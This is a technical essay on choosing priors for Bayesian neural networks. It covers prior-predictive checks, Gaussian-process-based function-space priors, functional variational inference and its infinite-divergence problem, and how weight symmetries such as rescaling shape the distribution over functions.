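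The two priors give different predictions as soon as data arrive. After one photograph of a cat, the independent prior still gives "cat" a probability of 10% for the next image. Under the other prior, the probability that "cat" is the dominant class rises from 10% to 91%. The probability of "cat" for the next image is then 0.91 × 0.91 + 0.09 × 0.01, or about 83%, even if that image shows a ship. As Williams argued, predictions depend on the joint distribution of the outputs at different inputs, which the average prediction does not capture.

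In *Initial Guessing Bias*, Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023) build this distinction into their method. They hold the weights fixed, measure the share of images for which each class scores highest, and then look at how that share varies between draws. In one experiment, they ran small untrained convolutional networks on the cat and dog images in CIFAR-10. With tanh units and average pooling, which replaces each small patch by its mean, the most common result was an even split. With ReLU units and max pooling, the networks most often classified every image as a cat or every image as a dog. The average over draws is 50% dogs in both cases. Francazi and colleagues found the same imbalance in residual networks and vision transformers, so it is not peculiar to ResNet-20.

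### A vague prior that fixes the entropy

Wenzel and colleagues had a precedent for a harmless-looking prior with strong hidden effects. Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek (2002), in *Entropy and Inference, Revisited*, studied the problem of learning the probabilities q₁, …, q_K of K possible outcomes, such as the words of a language, from a sample. A common choice is the Dirichlet prior, whose density is proportional to

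q₁^(β−1) · q₂^(β−1) · … · q_K^(β−1).

At β = 1 the prior seems as vague as possible, because this density is constant and every list of probabilities that sums to 1 is equally likely.

Now consider the entropy, S = −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. It is 0 bits when one outcome is certain and log₂ K bits when all outcomes are equally likely. With 1,000 outcomes it can lie anywhere between 0 and 9.97 bits. Its average under the Dirichlet prior is

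(ψ(Kβ + 1) − ψ(β + 1)) / ln 2,

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. For K = 1,000 and β = 1 this gives 9.36 bits, and the corresponding formula for the spread gives a standard deviation of only 0.025 bits. A user who chose this prior to avoid assumptions has in effect declared the entropy known to within about 0.1 bits.

The entropy stays in a narrow range because it is a sum of many small terms whose fluctuations largely cancel. The length of a Gaussian weight vector is nearly constant for the same reason. Changing β mostly shifts this range. At β = 0.02 the average entropy is about 5.1 bits, and no value of β gives a standard deviation above roughly 0.61 bits.

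Nemenman and colleagues found that data correct the error slowly, because the prior dominates the estimated entropy until the sample covers the possible outcomes well. *Low probability states, data statistics, and entropy estimation* (2022) also points out that the estimates have low variance, so they look certain even when they are wrong. Wolpert and Wolf had calculated the average and spread of the entropy under these priors in an earlier paper, but did not recognise the problem.

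Nemenman and colleagues address this by averaging over many values of β, weighted so that the entropy is distributed almost uniformly over its whole range. In tests with 1,000 possible outcomes, the error in the estimated entropy fell to about 10% after only 30 observations. The logic is similar to that of Neal's advice to give the scale of the incoming weights a prior that spans a few orders of magnitude.

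The Dirichlet result proves that a prior can be flat in one description and sharply concentrated in another, but it is only an analogy for neural networks. Evidence that Gaussian weights behave this way has to come from the networks themselves. The hidden assumption also differs, because the ResNet-20 prior makes it very likely that some classes will dominate but leaves open which ones.

### The reply: a smaller variance

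Wilson and Izmailov answer that the check reveals little more than a badly chosen σ. Their one-sided draws came from a variance of 10, ten times the value in the original check. They also plotted two draws at each of several scales, and over quite a range of σ, each function spread its probability fairly evenly across the classes. They suggest choosing σ by cross-validation or by matching a standard weight-decay setting, which gave 0.24 for their network.

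They also argue that a small amount of data corrects a badly chosen scale. Using the variance of 10 again, they drew networks from the posterior after 10, 100 and 1,000 training images, at most 2% of the training set. They report that the posterior quickly corrected the size of the scores, so one class no longer dominated as it had under the prior.

The reply deals well with overconfidence, which depends on the size of the scores, but less well with the complaint that the functions give all images the same answer. Suppose a network gives "cat" and "dog" the scores 3.0 and 1.0 for one image, and 2.9 and 1.1 for another. The softmax function turns these into cat probabilities of 88% and 86%. If all the scores are ten times smaller, both probabilities are about 55%. The two classes are now almost equally probable, but "cat" is still the top class for both images, and the network's outputs for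 the two images differ even less than before.

Wenzel and colleagues ran into this trade-off when they generated artificial data from a small ReLU network with five inputs and three classes. With a standard deviation of 1 for every weight, all the outputs fell into one class. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the labels were more varied but hardly depended on the inputs. They settled on He-scaled Gaussian weights, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for the biases. So a Gaussian prior was usable for a network of this size, but only after they scaled the weights and biases differently.

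A fairer test of the reply doesn't depend on the size of the scores. Pearce, Foong and Brintrup (2020), in *Structured Weight Priors for Convolutional Neural Networks*, recorded only which class had the highest score for each image, then computed the entropy of the class counts. They used He-scaled weights and zero biases, and averaged over 500 draws. An even split between ten classes would have an entropy of 2.3 with natural logarithms, or 3.3 with base 2.

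| | one layer | two layers | three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.24 | 1.12 | 1.01 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothes) | 1.04 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

All these values are far below an even split, and they fall as the networks get deeper. Multiplying the scores by a constant would not change the values. When Pearce and colleagues replaced the first layer's independent weights with random edge-like patterns, the one-layer value for CIFAR-10 rose to 1.05, so the choice of weight prior matters here.

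Their results also qualify the finding that images of the same class have more strongly correlated scores. In one-layer convolutional networks, the correlations on MNIST were 0.76 within a class and 0.66 between classes. On CIFAR-10 they were 0.89 and 0.88, so the prior hardly separates these photographs by class.

Strong correlations between all images are closely connected to one-sided class counts. As a rough model, suppose that the scores are jointly normal, that every pair of images has the correlation of about 0.9 that Wilson and Izmailov found on average, and that the scores of two classes are independent and equally variable. Nine tenths of the variance in the difference between the two scores is then common to all images in a draw, and one tenth is specific to each image. The share of images that go to the first class is

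Φ(z √(0.9/0.1)) = Φ(3z),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is a standard normal number that takes one value per draw. In about two thirds of draws, one of the two classes gets more than 90% of the images. If the correlation were 0.5, this would happen in only a fifth of draws. The scale of the scores does not appear in the formula, so a smaller σ helps only if it also lowers the correlations.

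Wilson and Izmailov agree that correlations matter more than scale. In their view, the covariance between outputs still affects predictions even with very large datasets, while data quickly correct the scale. Whether Gaussian weights produce good correlations remains in dispute.

### What a check cannot show

The verdict on a prior depends on which summaries of its draws are used. A prior that labels every image independently at random passes any test based on class shares, because its draws divide the images almost evenly. Only a summary that compares different images can reveal that their labels are unrelated. Pearce and colleagues therefore also examined correlations and how well a random network's decision boundary separates two real classes.

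If sensible functions have a total prior probability of 0.1%, a check with 100 draws from the prior will miss them about nine times out of ten. Yet that probability may be enough for learning. A function that predicts the correct labels with near certainty gains a factor of about ten per image over functions that give each correct label a probability of 10%, so three images would offset a thousandfold disadvantage in the prior. This is a best case, but it shows why a prior whose typical draws are poor may still adapt quickly to data.

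A failed check also does not show whether a modeller should change the weight prior or the architecture. Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues (2025), in *Where You Place the Norm Matters*, kept the same Gaussian distribution for the weights of ReLU networks and moved only the normalisation layers. With normalisation after the activation, single draws of the weights divided the inputs almost evenly between two classes. With normalisation before the activation, one class often dominated, to a degree that depended on the depth and the type of normalisation. The bell shape of the Gaussian does not seem to be responsible, because the theory in *Initial Guessing Bias* covers any independent zero-mean weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the layer's width. Any accidental information therefore comes from the weight prior and the architecture together.

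Finally, implausible draws do not prove that predictions will be poor. Gelman and colleagues note that the aim of generating realistic data can conflict with the aim of predicting well. Their example is the half-Cauchy distribution, a heavy-tailed prior that statisticians have recommended for standard deviations because of the estimates it produces. With a scale of 1, it generates a standard deviation above 50 slightly more than 1% of the time, which is unrealistic for most sensibly scaled problems.

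## The case for stating the prior on functions directly

Someone who models the carbon dioxide concentration at Mauna Loa knows before seeing the data that it rises over the years and follows a seasonal cycle. An engineer may know that a composite gets stiffer as its share of fibres increases. These beliefs concern trend, period, smoothness and range, and it is hard to see which variances for a network's weights would express them. A prior-predictive check can expose a mismatch, but the modeller still has to guess which change to the weight prior would fix it. Researchers who want the prior on functions first write down a distribution over functions and then make the network conform to it.

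The usual choice is a Gaussian process, because its kernel has parameters with a plain meaning. Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2020), in *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning*, mostly use the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

k(x, x′) = α² exp(−|x − x′|²/l²).

The amplitude α is the standard deviation of the function's value at any one input, so α = 10 puts about 95% of values between −20 and 20. The lengthscale l determines how quickly the function can change. With l = 1, the correlation between function values is 0.78 for inputs 0.5 apart and 0.02 for inputs 2 apart. With l = 4, it is 0.78 for inputs 2 apart. Other kernels give periodic or jagged functions.

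A modeller with such a kernel could drop the network, but would then lose its ability to learn features and handle large datasets. There are two main ways to keep the network. One is to find a weight distribution whose random functions resemble the chosen process. The other is to put the function prior into the objective that training maximises.

### Fitting the weight prior to a Gaussian process

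In Neal's infinite-width limit, the activation and the variances determine the kernel. Alberts and Bilionis (2026) write in *Bayesian neural networks with interpretable priors from Mercer kernels* that deriving an activation from a chosen kernel works only in certain cases. Most researchers therefore keep the network as it is and adjust the distribution of its weights.

Flam-Shepherd and colleagues tried this in 2017 by minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the network's functions to the target process. KL(q ‖ p) is the average of log(q/p) over draws from q, where q is the density of the network's outputs and p is the density of the target process. The network's outputs are easy to sample, but q has no formula. According to Tran and colleagues, Flam-Shepherd's group left out the term that depends on q and stopped the optimisation early to limit the error this caused. When Tran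 and colleagues repeated the approach, the match improved for a few iterations and then got worse.

Their own method uses the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance over which one must move the probability of one distribution to turn it into the other. For two distributions concentrated at the points 0 and 0.1, the Wasserstein distance is 0.1, whereas the KL divergence is infinite. The Wasserstein distance also has an equivalent form that needs only samples:

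W = max over φ of { E[φ(f_GP)] − E[φ(f_NN)] }.

Here f_GP is a list of function values drawn from the Gaussian process, and f_NN is a list drawn from the network at the same inputs. The maximum is over all functions φ whose output changes by no more than the distance between any two inputs. Tran and colleagues use a second, small neural network as φ.

For regression, each round of the algorithm starts with 100 measurement inputs, of which 70% are training inputs and the rest are random points. The algorithm draws 128 functions from the process and 128 from the network, and trains φ for 200 steps to widen the gap between the two averages. It then adjusts the weight prior by one step to narrow the gap. The rounds continue until the prior settles, and sampling from the posterior comes afterwards. The algorithm does not use the training labels to fit the prior, so the result is still a prior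 in the ordinary sense.

Tran and colleagues fitted three families of weight prior. The simplest keeps independent zero-mean Gaussians and adjusts two variances per layer, one for the weights and one for the biases, so a network with two hidden layers has six numbers to adjust. The second draws each of these variances from an inverse-gamma distribution and adjusts that distribution's parameters, so all the weights in a layer share a random scale. The third passes Gaussian weights through a normalising flow, a series of invertible transformations that can produce correlated and non-Gaussian weights. The flow matched the target closely in a one-dimensional example, but its number of parameters grows with the size of the network, so Tran and colleagues used it only for some of the regression tasks.

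They compared the fitted priors with N(0, 1) weights in networks that divide each layer's sum by the square root of its number of inputs, so the baseline already had the scaling that Neal's argument requires. With two hidden layers of tanh units, the fitted Gaussian had a lower average test error on seven of eight public regression datasets, and the result on the eighth was inconclusive. The error fell from 5.49 to 4.80 on the concrete strength data and from 4.38 to 3.66 on the protein data. The advantage was less reliable with eight hidden layers, where the fitted Gaussian was slightly worse than N(0, 1) on three datasets, including the protein data (4.59 against 4.53). The fitted prior with random variances reached 3.98 on the protein data at this depth, which suggests that two fixed variances per layer give too little freedom in deep networks.

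For image classification, Tran and colleagues also tested random variances without fitting them to any process, which allows a finer comparison. The table gives test accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 for three convolutional networks.

| | LeNet-5 | PreResNet-20 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) weights | 74.65 | 85.34 | 81.47 |
| Gaussian weights, fitted | 75.15 | 86.86 | 83.34 |
| Random variances, not fitted | 75.22 | 87.26 | 86.03 |
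| Random variances, fitted | 76.51 | 88.20 | 87.03 |
| Five ordinary trained networks, averaged | 71.13 | 87.77 | 81.96 |

Fitting raised accuracy in every pair, by 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points. But in VGG-16, random variances alone raised accuracy by 4.6 points, and fitting them added only one more point. Unfitted random variances also beat the fitted Gaussian on four of seven smaller classification datasets. Much of the gain over the default therefore came from a more flexible weight prior, which a modeller can use without stating any belief about functions.

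### A prior from the kernel's eigenfunctions

Alberts and Bilionis avoid the search for good variances by writing the density of the weights directly in terms of the function that the weights compute. They start from Mercer's theorem, which splits a kernel into a sum,

k(s, t) = Σₙ λₙ φₙ(s) φₙ(t).

The φₙ are fixed functions, the kernel's eigenfunctions, and the λₙ are positive numbers that shrink towards zero. A draw from the Gaussian process is a sum of these eigenfunctions with independent normal coefficients, and the coefficient of φₙ has variance λₙ. The coefficient of φₙ in the network's function f is cₙ(w) = ∫ f(t; w) φₙ(t) dt. Alberts and Bilionis define the prior by

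log p(w) = −½ Σₙ cₙ(w)²/λₙ + constant,

where the sum stops after K terms.

For Brownian motion on the interval from 0 to 1, the eigenfunctions are sine waves and λₙ = 1/(π²(n − ½)²). The variance of the 20th coefficient is about 1,500 times smaller than that of the first, so the prior gives rapid oscillations a much lower density than slow ones of the same size. To sample weights from this prior, Alberts and Bilionis use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which takes small steps towards higher density and adds noise to each step. At each step, they estimate the sum from a random selection of inputs and eigenfunctions. They use two separate batches of inputs to estimate each squared coefficient, because the square of a noisy estimate is too large on average.

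The quality of the match depends on K and the width. The first 20 eigenfunctions account for about 99% of the variance of Brownian motion, yet with K = 20 the random functions reproduced only its slow movements. With K = 1,000 and a hidden layer of 1,000 units, a statistical test detected no difference between the distribution of the network's values and the true one at most inputs, though it still detected one near zero. Wider networks generally matched better, but 2,500 units did about as well as 1,000. Extra hidden layers made the match worse. Some difference must remain at any finite width, because a network of sigmoid units is smooth and a Brownian path has no slope anywhere.

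Alberts and Bilionis present these experiments as evidence of convergence and leave a proof for later work. The network's symmetries are one reason a proof may be difficult. The density depends only on the function, so all weight settings in an equivalence set receive the same density, and the probability of a function also depends on how much of the weight space computes it. For example, giving each pair of weights in the network f(x) = w₁w₂x the density that a standard normal assigns to the slope w₁w₂ does not put a standard normal prior on the slope. The integral of exp(−(w₁w₂)²/2) over both weights is infinite, so this is not a probability distribution. ReLU networks have the same problem because of their scale symmetry. A sampler that starts from ordinary weights and runs for a limited time may never reveal this problem.

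The construction also excludes some popular targets. For the RBF kernel, Alberts and Bilionis found that the calculations became unstable after roughly 100 eigenfunctions, too few for a good match. The method is easier to use when the modeller chooses the eigenfunctions. For the Mauna Loa data, they used a rising straight line as the mean and sines and cosines with the seasonal period as eigenfunctions. Given four years of data, the network continued the seasonal cycle through the next two. They compared it with a network that had independent Gaussian weights, but that network had three hidden layers of 64 units, while the network with the new prior had one layer of 1,500 units and sine and cosine inputs. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the prior from that of the architecture.

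### What the weights need: correlations

When converting a function prior into a weight prior, it helps to know which features of the weight distribution matter. Ghorbanian, Casaprima and Olivier (2024), in *Empowering Bayesian Neural Networks with Functional Priors through Anchored Ensembling*, studied this for applications in mechanics. They chose four priors on functions of one input. Three were Gaussian processes around the line 2x, with lengthscales of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.05. The fourth was a small Gaussian process around the curve 5ux³, with u drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, so its functions agree closely near x = 0 and spread out towards the ends.

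For each prior, Ghorbanian and colleagues drew 100 functions and trained one network to copy each. Each network had four hidden layers of 50 units and 7,801 weights and biases. All 100 started from the same weights plus a little random noise. This shared start matters because of permutation symmetry. Networks that start from unrelated weights may use different units for the same job, which would make the average of "the first unit's weight" over the networks meaningless.

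Unlike weights drawn from an isotropic Gaussian, the trained weights had nonzero means, variances that differed between layers, and heavier tails than a normal distribution, and many of them were correlated. Their average variance rose from 0.0018 for the smoothest prior to 0.067 for the most wiggly one. Ghorbanian and colleagues drew new weights from four distributions and looked at the resulting curves to find out which of these features carried the information about functions.

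| Distribution of the weights | Resulting functions |
|---|---|
| Isotropic Gaussian with mean zero | No rising trend |
| Independent Gaussians with the learned means and layer variances | Trend recovered, but not the varying spread of the fourth prior |
| The same with heavier tails | Much the same as with independent Gaussians |
| Gaussian with the learned means and correlations | Trend and spread recovered, though not perfectly |

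The fourth prior suggests why correlations between weights matter. Most of the variation between its functions comes from the single number u. When u changes, many weights have to change together for the curve to rise at one end, fall at the other and stay still in the middle. Drawing the weights independently loses this coordination, whatever the shape of each weight's distribution. Consistent with this, a few directions in weight space accounted for most of the variation between the networks trained on this prior.

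A full table of correlations between 7,801 weights would have about 30 million entries, but the calculation stays manageable because 100 networks can differ from their average in at most 99 directions. The ranking of the features is of limited generality because Ghorbanian and colleagues judged the curves by eye, tested only functions of one input, and never combined heavy tails with correlations. The isotropic Gaussian also had the small variances of the trained weights instead of variances tuned to give good functions, but independent zero-mean weights could not have produced the rising trend at any variance.

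Ghorbanian and colleagues turned the result into a method called anchored ensembling. Each network first learns to copy one function from the prior. It then trains on a slightly perturbed copy of the data, with a penalty for moving away from its earlier weights. The learned correlations set the size of the penalty in each direction. The spread of the finished networks approximates the posterior uncertainty. In a one-dimensional test, the same method without correlations fitted the data less well under a smooth prior and underestimated the uncertainty under a flexible one.

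They also predicted five properties of a fibre composite from 50 simulations whose inputs followed a different distribution from the test cases. The average error was 0.16, compared with 0.24 for an ordinary ensemble with no prior, and the stated uncertainty matched the actual errors better. The prior's average was a straight line that Ghorbanian and colleagues had fitted to the training data, so some of the advantage may come from that line rather than from the treatment of the weights.

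### Putting the function prior into the objective

The second approach does not need a weight prior at all. It builds on variational inference, which replaces the posterior with the best member of a convenient family, such as Gaussian distributions over the weights. The best member q is the one that maximises the evidence lower bound,

E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ p).

The first term measures how well networks drawn from q fit the data, and the second penalises q for departing from the prior p. *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) keeps q as a distribution that generates networks but computes the penalty between distributions over functions. The prior p can then be a Gaussian process or any other random function that the modeller can sample.

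Sun and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between two distributions over functions is the supremum, roughly the largest value, of the divergences between their outputs at all finite sets of inputs. Nobody can search all such sets, so they used randomly chosen measurement inputs. They also had to approximate the unknown density of the network's outputs. In their experiments, the method extrapolated well with several structured priors and worked on large datasets.

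A year later, *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* (Burt et al., 2020) showed that the exact objective is unusable for most of the priors that motivated the method. The divergence between a network and a Gaussian process is generally infinite, so the bound is minus infinity for every q and cannot be used to choose between them.

The reason is that a network's outputs can outnumber its weights. If a network has seven weights, its outputs at eight inputs depend on only seven numbers, so they cannot all vary freely. The possible outputs form a surface of at most seven dimensions in an eight-dimensional space. An ordinary Gaussian process spreads its probability over the whole space and gives such a surface probability zero. A network with a million weights has the same problem at a million and one inputs.

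A smaller case shows how the divergence grows. Let p be a standard normal distribution in the plane, and let q have variance 1 in one direction and ε in the other. Then

KL(q ‖ p) = ½(ε − 1 − ln ε).

This is 1.8 for ε = 0.01, 6.4 for ε = 10⁻⁶, and infinite when ε = 0 and q collapses onto a line.

The divergence computed on a finite set of measurement inputs can be finite even when the true divergence is infinite, which may hide the problem. In *Regularized KL-Divergence for Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian neural networks*, Cinquin and Bamler (2024) argue that approximating an infinite quantity is futile, and that the infinity explains the numerical instability that Sun and colleagues reported.

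One way to keep the divergence finite is to generate both q and the prior from weights of the same architecture. Burt and colleagues show that the divergence between the functions is then no larger than the divergence between the weights, which is normally finite. *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) uses this bound in a method for large networks. Cinquin and Bamler object that the modeller must then choose a distribution over weights again. They also found that rounding errors can make the calculation unstable in this case.

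Their own answer is a regularised divergence, which adds a small positive number γ to the variance in every direction before comparing the two distributions. No direction then has zero variance, and the result is always finite. To make the network's functions Gaussian, Cinquin and Bamler replace the network with a linear approximation around the average weights m,

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; m) + J(x; m)(w − m),

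where J contains the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. If w is normal, so are the outputs of this approximation. The regularised divergence then has a formula at any M inputs, and the error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/M. In their experiments, the trained networks picked up the smoothness or periodicity of the chosen process, and their uncertainty estimates were competitive with those of other Bayesian networks.

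The repair makes the size of the penalty depend partly on γ, which represents no belief about functions. When q lies on a line in the two-dimensional example, the regularised divergence is 1.8 for γ = 0.01 and 6.4 for γ = 10⁻⁶, and it has no finite limit as γ approaches zero. The objective is also no longer the standard evidence lower bound, so maximising it is not ordinary variational inference. Cinquin and Bamler accept this and take the infinite divergence as a sign that the standard framework is too restrictive for function priors.

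### Learning the prior from related data

A modeller with no kernel in mind may still have plenty of data from similar problems. Each related dataset gives an example of a plausible function, so the modeller can base a prior on what those functions have in common. Fortuin supports this idea with the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that no single prior is best for every task and that each may have its own best one. Tran and colleagues cite Amit and Meir (2018), who adjust the weight prior according to its performance on earlier tasks.

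Simulations can replace earlier datasets. Anchored ensembling needs only sample functions, which can come from a physical model that is inaccurate but takes little compute, run with randomly chosen parameters. Ghorbanian and colleagues also cite methods that train a generative network on data and physical laws and use its outputs as the function prior. Such priors can express regularities that nobody could write down as a kernel. However, errors in the simulator and differences between the old tasks and the new one carry over into the prior, and a learned distribution is harder to inspect than a lengthscale.

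### Objections

Methods that compare functions at measurement inputs control the prior only where those inputs lie. For CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues used 32 training images in each round, in an input space with 3,072 dimensions. Far from the data, the network's architecture also limits how well it can match the intended prior. Every tanh network flattens out as its input grows, whereas a function drawn from a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel keeps varying, so no choice of weights can make the two agree everywhere. This weakens the case for function priors in extrapolation, where the data constrain the function least and the prior matters most.

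As Ghorbanian and colleagues note, the choice of inputs (the measurement set) in function-space variational inference also influences the balance between the prior and the data. Bayes' rule itself has no setting that changes this balance.

More seriously, the target may be worse than the network's own inductive biases. Tran and colleagues call their choice of Gaussian processes "essentially heuristic" and know of no theory that makes Gaussian processes superior. Beliefs about smoothness are much harder to state for a function of 3,072 pixel values than for a curve over time. For CIFAR-10, the typical lengthscale in their target was 512. They report standardising all inputs, which makes the average squared distance between two images about 2 × 3,072, or 6,144. At that distance, the RBF kernel gives a correlation of exp(−6,144/512²), or about 0.98, between the function's values at the two images.

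This is higher than the average of 0.9 that Wilson and Izmailov found under N(0, I) weights. In the rough two-class model used earlier, one class would get more than 90% of the images in about 84% of draws, up from two thirds. The target would therefore fail the test that counted against the default prior. Tran and colleagues show that their fitted priors spread probability more evenly over the ten MNIST digits than N(0, 1) weights do, but that target had an amplitude of only 1, and small scores are enough to produce this effect. The accuracy gain on CIFAR-10 is real, but it is unlikely to come from the target describing image classifiers well.

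The fitted Gaussian prior may work for convolutional networks partly because it cannot exactly match its target, a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel on raw pixels. Fitting changes only the weight variances, so it keeps the convolutional structure, which Wilson and Izmailov credit with most of the useful inductive bias. An exact match would remove the influence of that structure on the prior. A target process is more likely to improve on the network's own bias in low-dimensional problems with well-understood trends or periods.

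The remaining objection is the amount of computation required, and how serious this is depends on the alternative. Drawing functions from a Gaussian process takes time that grows with the cube of the number of measurement inputs, and a target with a random lengthscale requires a new matrix calculation for every draw. Tran and colleagues point out that this computing time does not depend directly on the size of the dataset. For a network with one hidden layer, they compared their method with cross-validation over 6,561 combinations of four variances. Cross-validation found slightly better settings but used almost three months of processor time, while their method ran on a laptop with four cores. The eigenfunction prior shifts the computation to the sampling stage. In an example with 51 temperature measurements and a hidden layer of 32 units, Alberts and Bilionis took a million sampling steps.

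## Which symmetries change the distribution over functions

The eigenfunction prior had problems because a network can represent the same function with infinitely many weight settings. This redundancy could also distort the default Gaussian prior, since a function might become more probable just because more weight settings produce it. Whether this happens depends on the symmetry. Permutations and sign flips do not change the distribution over functions. Rescaling can make nearly flat functions more common, and spare units can strengthen or weaken such effects.

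### Permutations and sign flips

Suppose a transformation g turns each weight vector w into another vector, gw, that computes the same function. If w has density p, the transformed vector has density

p(g⁻¹w) / |det g|,

where |det g| is the factor by which g stretches volumes. Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries*, call a distribution invariant if this new density equals p for every g in the symmetry group. A permutation of hidden units only reorders the numbers in w, and a sign flip multiplies some of them by −1. Both preserve volumes, so |det g| = 1, and neither changes the sum of squared weights, so the isotropic Gaussian is invariant.

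The rest of the proof is a matter of counting. Let N be the number of copies of a typical function, which is M!·2^M for one layer of M tanh units. From each set of copies, pick the one whose outgoing weights are all positive and in decreasing order. These settings fill a region S₁ of weight space, and the symmetries map S₁ onto N − 1 other regions that hold the remaining copies. Let A be any set of functions, such as all those that rise between x = 0 and x = 1. By invariance, each region contributes the same probability to A, so

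P(f ∈ A) = N · P(w ∈ S₁ and f ∈ A).

If A contains all functions, the left side is 1, which shows that S₁ has probability 1/N. Dividing by this probability gives

P(f ∈ A | w ∈ S₁) = P(f ∈ A).

Discarding every draw outside S₁ therefore leaves the distribution over functions unchanged. Wiese and colleagues prove the corresponding result for predictions after training, and the argument also works without data. In one of their test networks, which has three hidden layers of 16 tanh units, at least 2.58·10⁵⁴ weight settings produce the same typical function. Each setting lies in a different region, and every region has the same tiny share of the prior probability and the same distribution over functions.

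Some weight settings have fewer distinct copies, such as those in which two units have identical weights and swapping them changes nothing. The Gaussian prior gives these settings a total probability of zero, so they don't affect the result. Permutations and sign flips give the posterior more peaks, which makes it harder to approximate, but they don't make any function more probable than another.

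The proof requires the units within a layer to have the same distribution. Variances may still differ between layers, or between a unit's incoming and outgoing weights, because a permutation only exchanges weights of the same kind. Neal's scaling with width therefore preserves permutation invariance. Invariance under sign flips requires only that the weights be independent and have distributions symmetric about zero.

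Unequal variances across the units of one layer break permutation invariance, as Kobialka and colleagues note. Suppose the outgoing weights of two units have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and all other variances are equal. The prior density at outgoing weights (2, 0.5) is then about 1,100 times the density at the swapped pair (0.5, 2). Keeping only the weight settings where the first unit has the larger outgoing weight would change the distribution over functions.

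Even so, the symmetry itself does not change the distribution over functions. Averaging this unequal prior over both orders of the units makes it invariant and leaves that distribution exactly the same, because reordering units never changes the function. Gelberg and colleagues use the same averaging to improve approximate posteriors. Unequal variances do favour different functions from equal ones, for example by letting a few units dominate, but this effect comes from the modeller's choice of variances.

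### Rescaling

In the two-weight network f(x) = w₁w₂x, rescaling (w₁, w₂) to (cw₁, w₂/c) preserves areas in the weight plane, so |det g| is again 1. But it changes w₁² + w₂², so the Gaussian isn't invariant. To find the distribution of the slope β = w₁w₂, we must add up the density over all pairs with the same product.

Fix w₁ at some value w. The slope is β when w₂ = β/w, and an interval of slopes of width dβ corresponds to an interval of w₂ of width dβ/|w|. This factor 1/|w| is the Jacobian of the change of variables. Writing φ for the standard normal density and integrating over w gives

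p(β) = ∫ φ(w) φ(β/w) (1/|w|) dw = (1/2π) ∫ exp(−½(w² + β²/w²)) (1/|w|) dw.

Positive and negative values of w contribute equally, so it is enough to double the positive half. Now substitute w = √|β|·eᵗ. The sum w² + β²/w² becomes 2|β| cosh 2t, and dw/w becomes dt, so

p(β) = (1/π) ∫ exp(−|β| cosh 2t) dt = K₀(|β|)/π,

with t running from −∞ to ∞. K₀ is a modified Bessel function of the second kind, and this integral is one of its standard definitions. Gaunt (2021), in *The basic distributional theory for the product of zero mean correlated normal random variables*, gives the formula for any variances and correlation, and traces work on this distribution back to 1936.

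The next table compares this density with the standard normal and the Laplace density ½e^(−|β|), which has a sharp but finite peak at zero.

| Slope β | Two-weight network | Standard normal | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.004 | 0.025 |

As β approaches zero, the network's density grows without limit, roughly as −(1/π) ln|β|, but slowly enough that the total probability is still 1.

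The Laplace column is what someone would get by looking only at the best weight pair for each slope. That pair is the balanced one, whose penalty ½(w₁² + w₂²) equals |β|, because

½(w₁² + w₂²) − |w₁w₂| = ½(|w₁| − |w₂|)²,

which is zero for weights of the same size and positive otherwise. Treating |β| as the negative logarithm of the slope's density would give the Laplace distribution. The true density also takes all the unbalanced pairs into account, and it can be split into two factors:

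p(β) = (1/π) · e^(−|β|) · L(β), where L(β) = ∫ exp(−|β|(cosh 2t − 1)) dt.

The first factor, e^(−|β|), comes from the pair of weights with the highest prior density among those that give slope β. The variable t measures the imbalance between the two weights, whose sizes have ratio e^(2t), and L(β) is the effective length of the range of t that the prior allows. L(β) is 4.77 for a slope of 0.01 and 1.14 for a slope of 1. The density is about 11 times as high at the smaller slope, with a factor of 2.7 coming from e^(−|β|) and a factor of 4.2 from L(β).

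Small slopes have a longer range of plausible weight pairs because their two weights can be very unequal without greatly lowering the prior density. Two weights of 0.1 give a slope of 0.01. Weights of 1 and 0.01 give the same slope, and their density is only 39% lower, although one weight is a hundred times the other. For a slope of 1, the same ratio requires weights of 10 and 0.1, and the density is lower than that of two weights of 1 by a factor of e⁴⁹.

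This difference in length doesn't affect weight decay, which is used to find a single best setting. In practice, training may not find the balanced setting. Laurent and colleagues proved that exactly one rescaled version of a ReLU network has the smallest sum of squared weights, excluding biases, but the small networks they trained with weight decay never reached it.

With a Gaussian prior, keeping one copy of each function also fails for rescaling, because the resulting distribution depends on which copies we keep. If we keep only the pairs with w₁ = 1, every slope appears exactly once, and the slopes follow a standard normal distribution. If we keep the pairs with w₁ = 2 instead, every slope again appears once, but the standard deviation is 2. Wiese and colleagues restrict their proof to finite numbers of copies, and their remark that similar reasoning applies to ReLU rescaling does not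 hold for a Gaussian prior.

The only proper prior that is invariant under rescaling sets both weights to zero, and so allows a single function. Rescaling by c = 2 moves the band of weight pairs with 1 ≤ |w₁| < 2 to the band with 2 ≤ |w₁| < 4, then to the one with 4 ≤ |w₁| < 8, and rescaling by ½ moves it towards zero. An invariant prior must give all these bands the same probability. There are infinitely many of them and they don't overlap, so that probability must be zero, or the total would be infinite. Since the bands together cover every nonzero value of w₁, w₁ must be zero with probability one. The same argument applies to w₂.

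Gelberg and colleagues justify an invariant prior by saying that all weight configurations that give the same function are equally likely before seeing data. This is reasonable for permutations, the only symmetries they treat, but no proper prior can make all rescaled versions of a network's weights equally likely.

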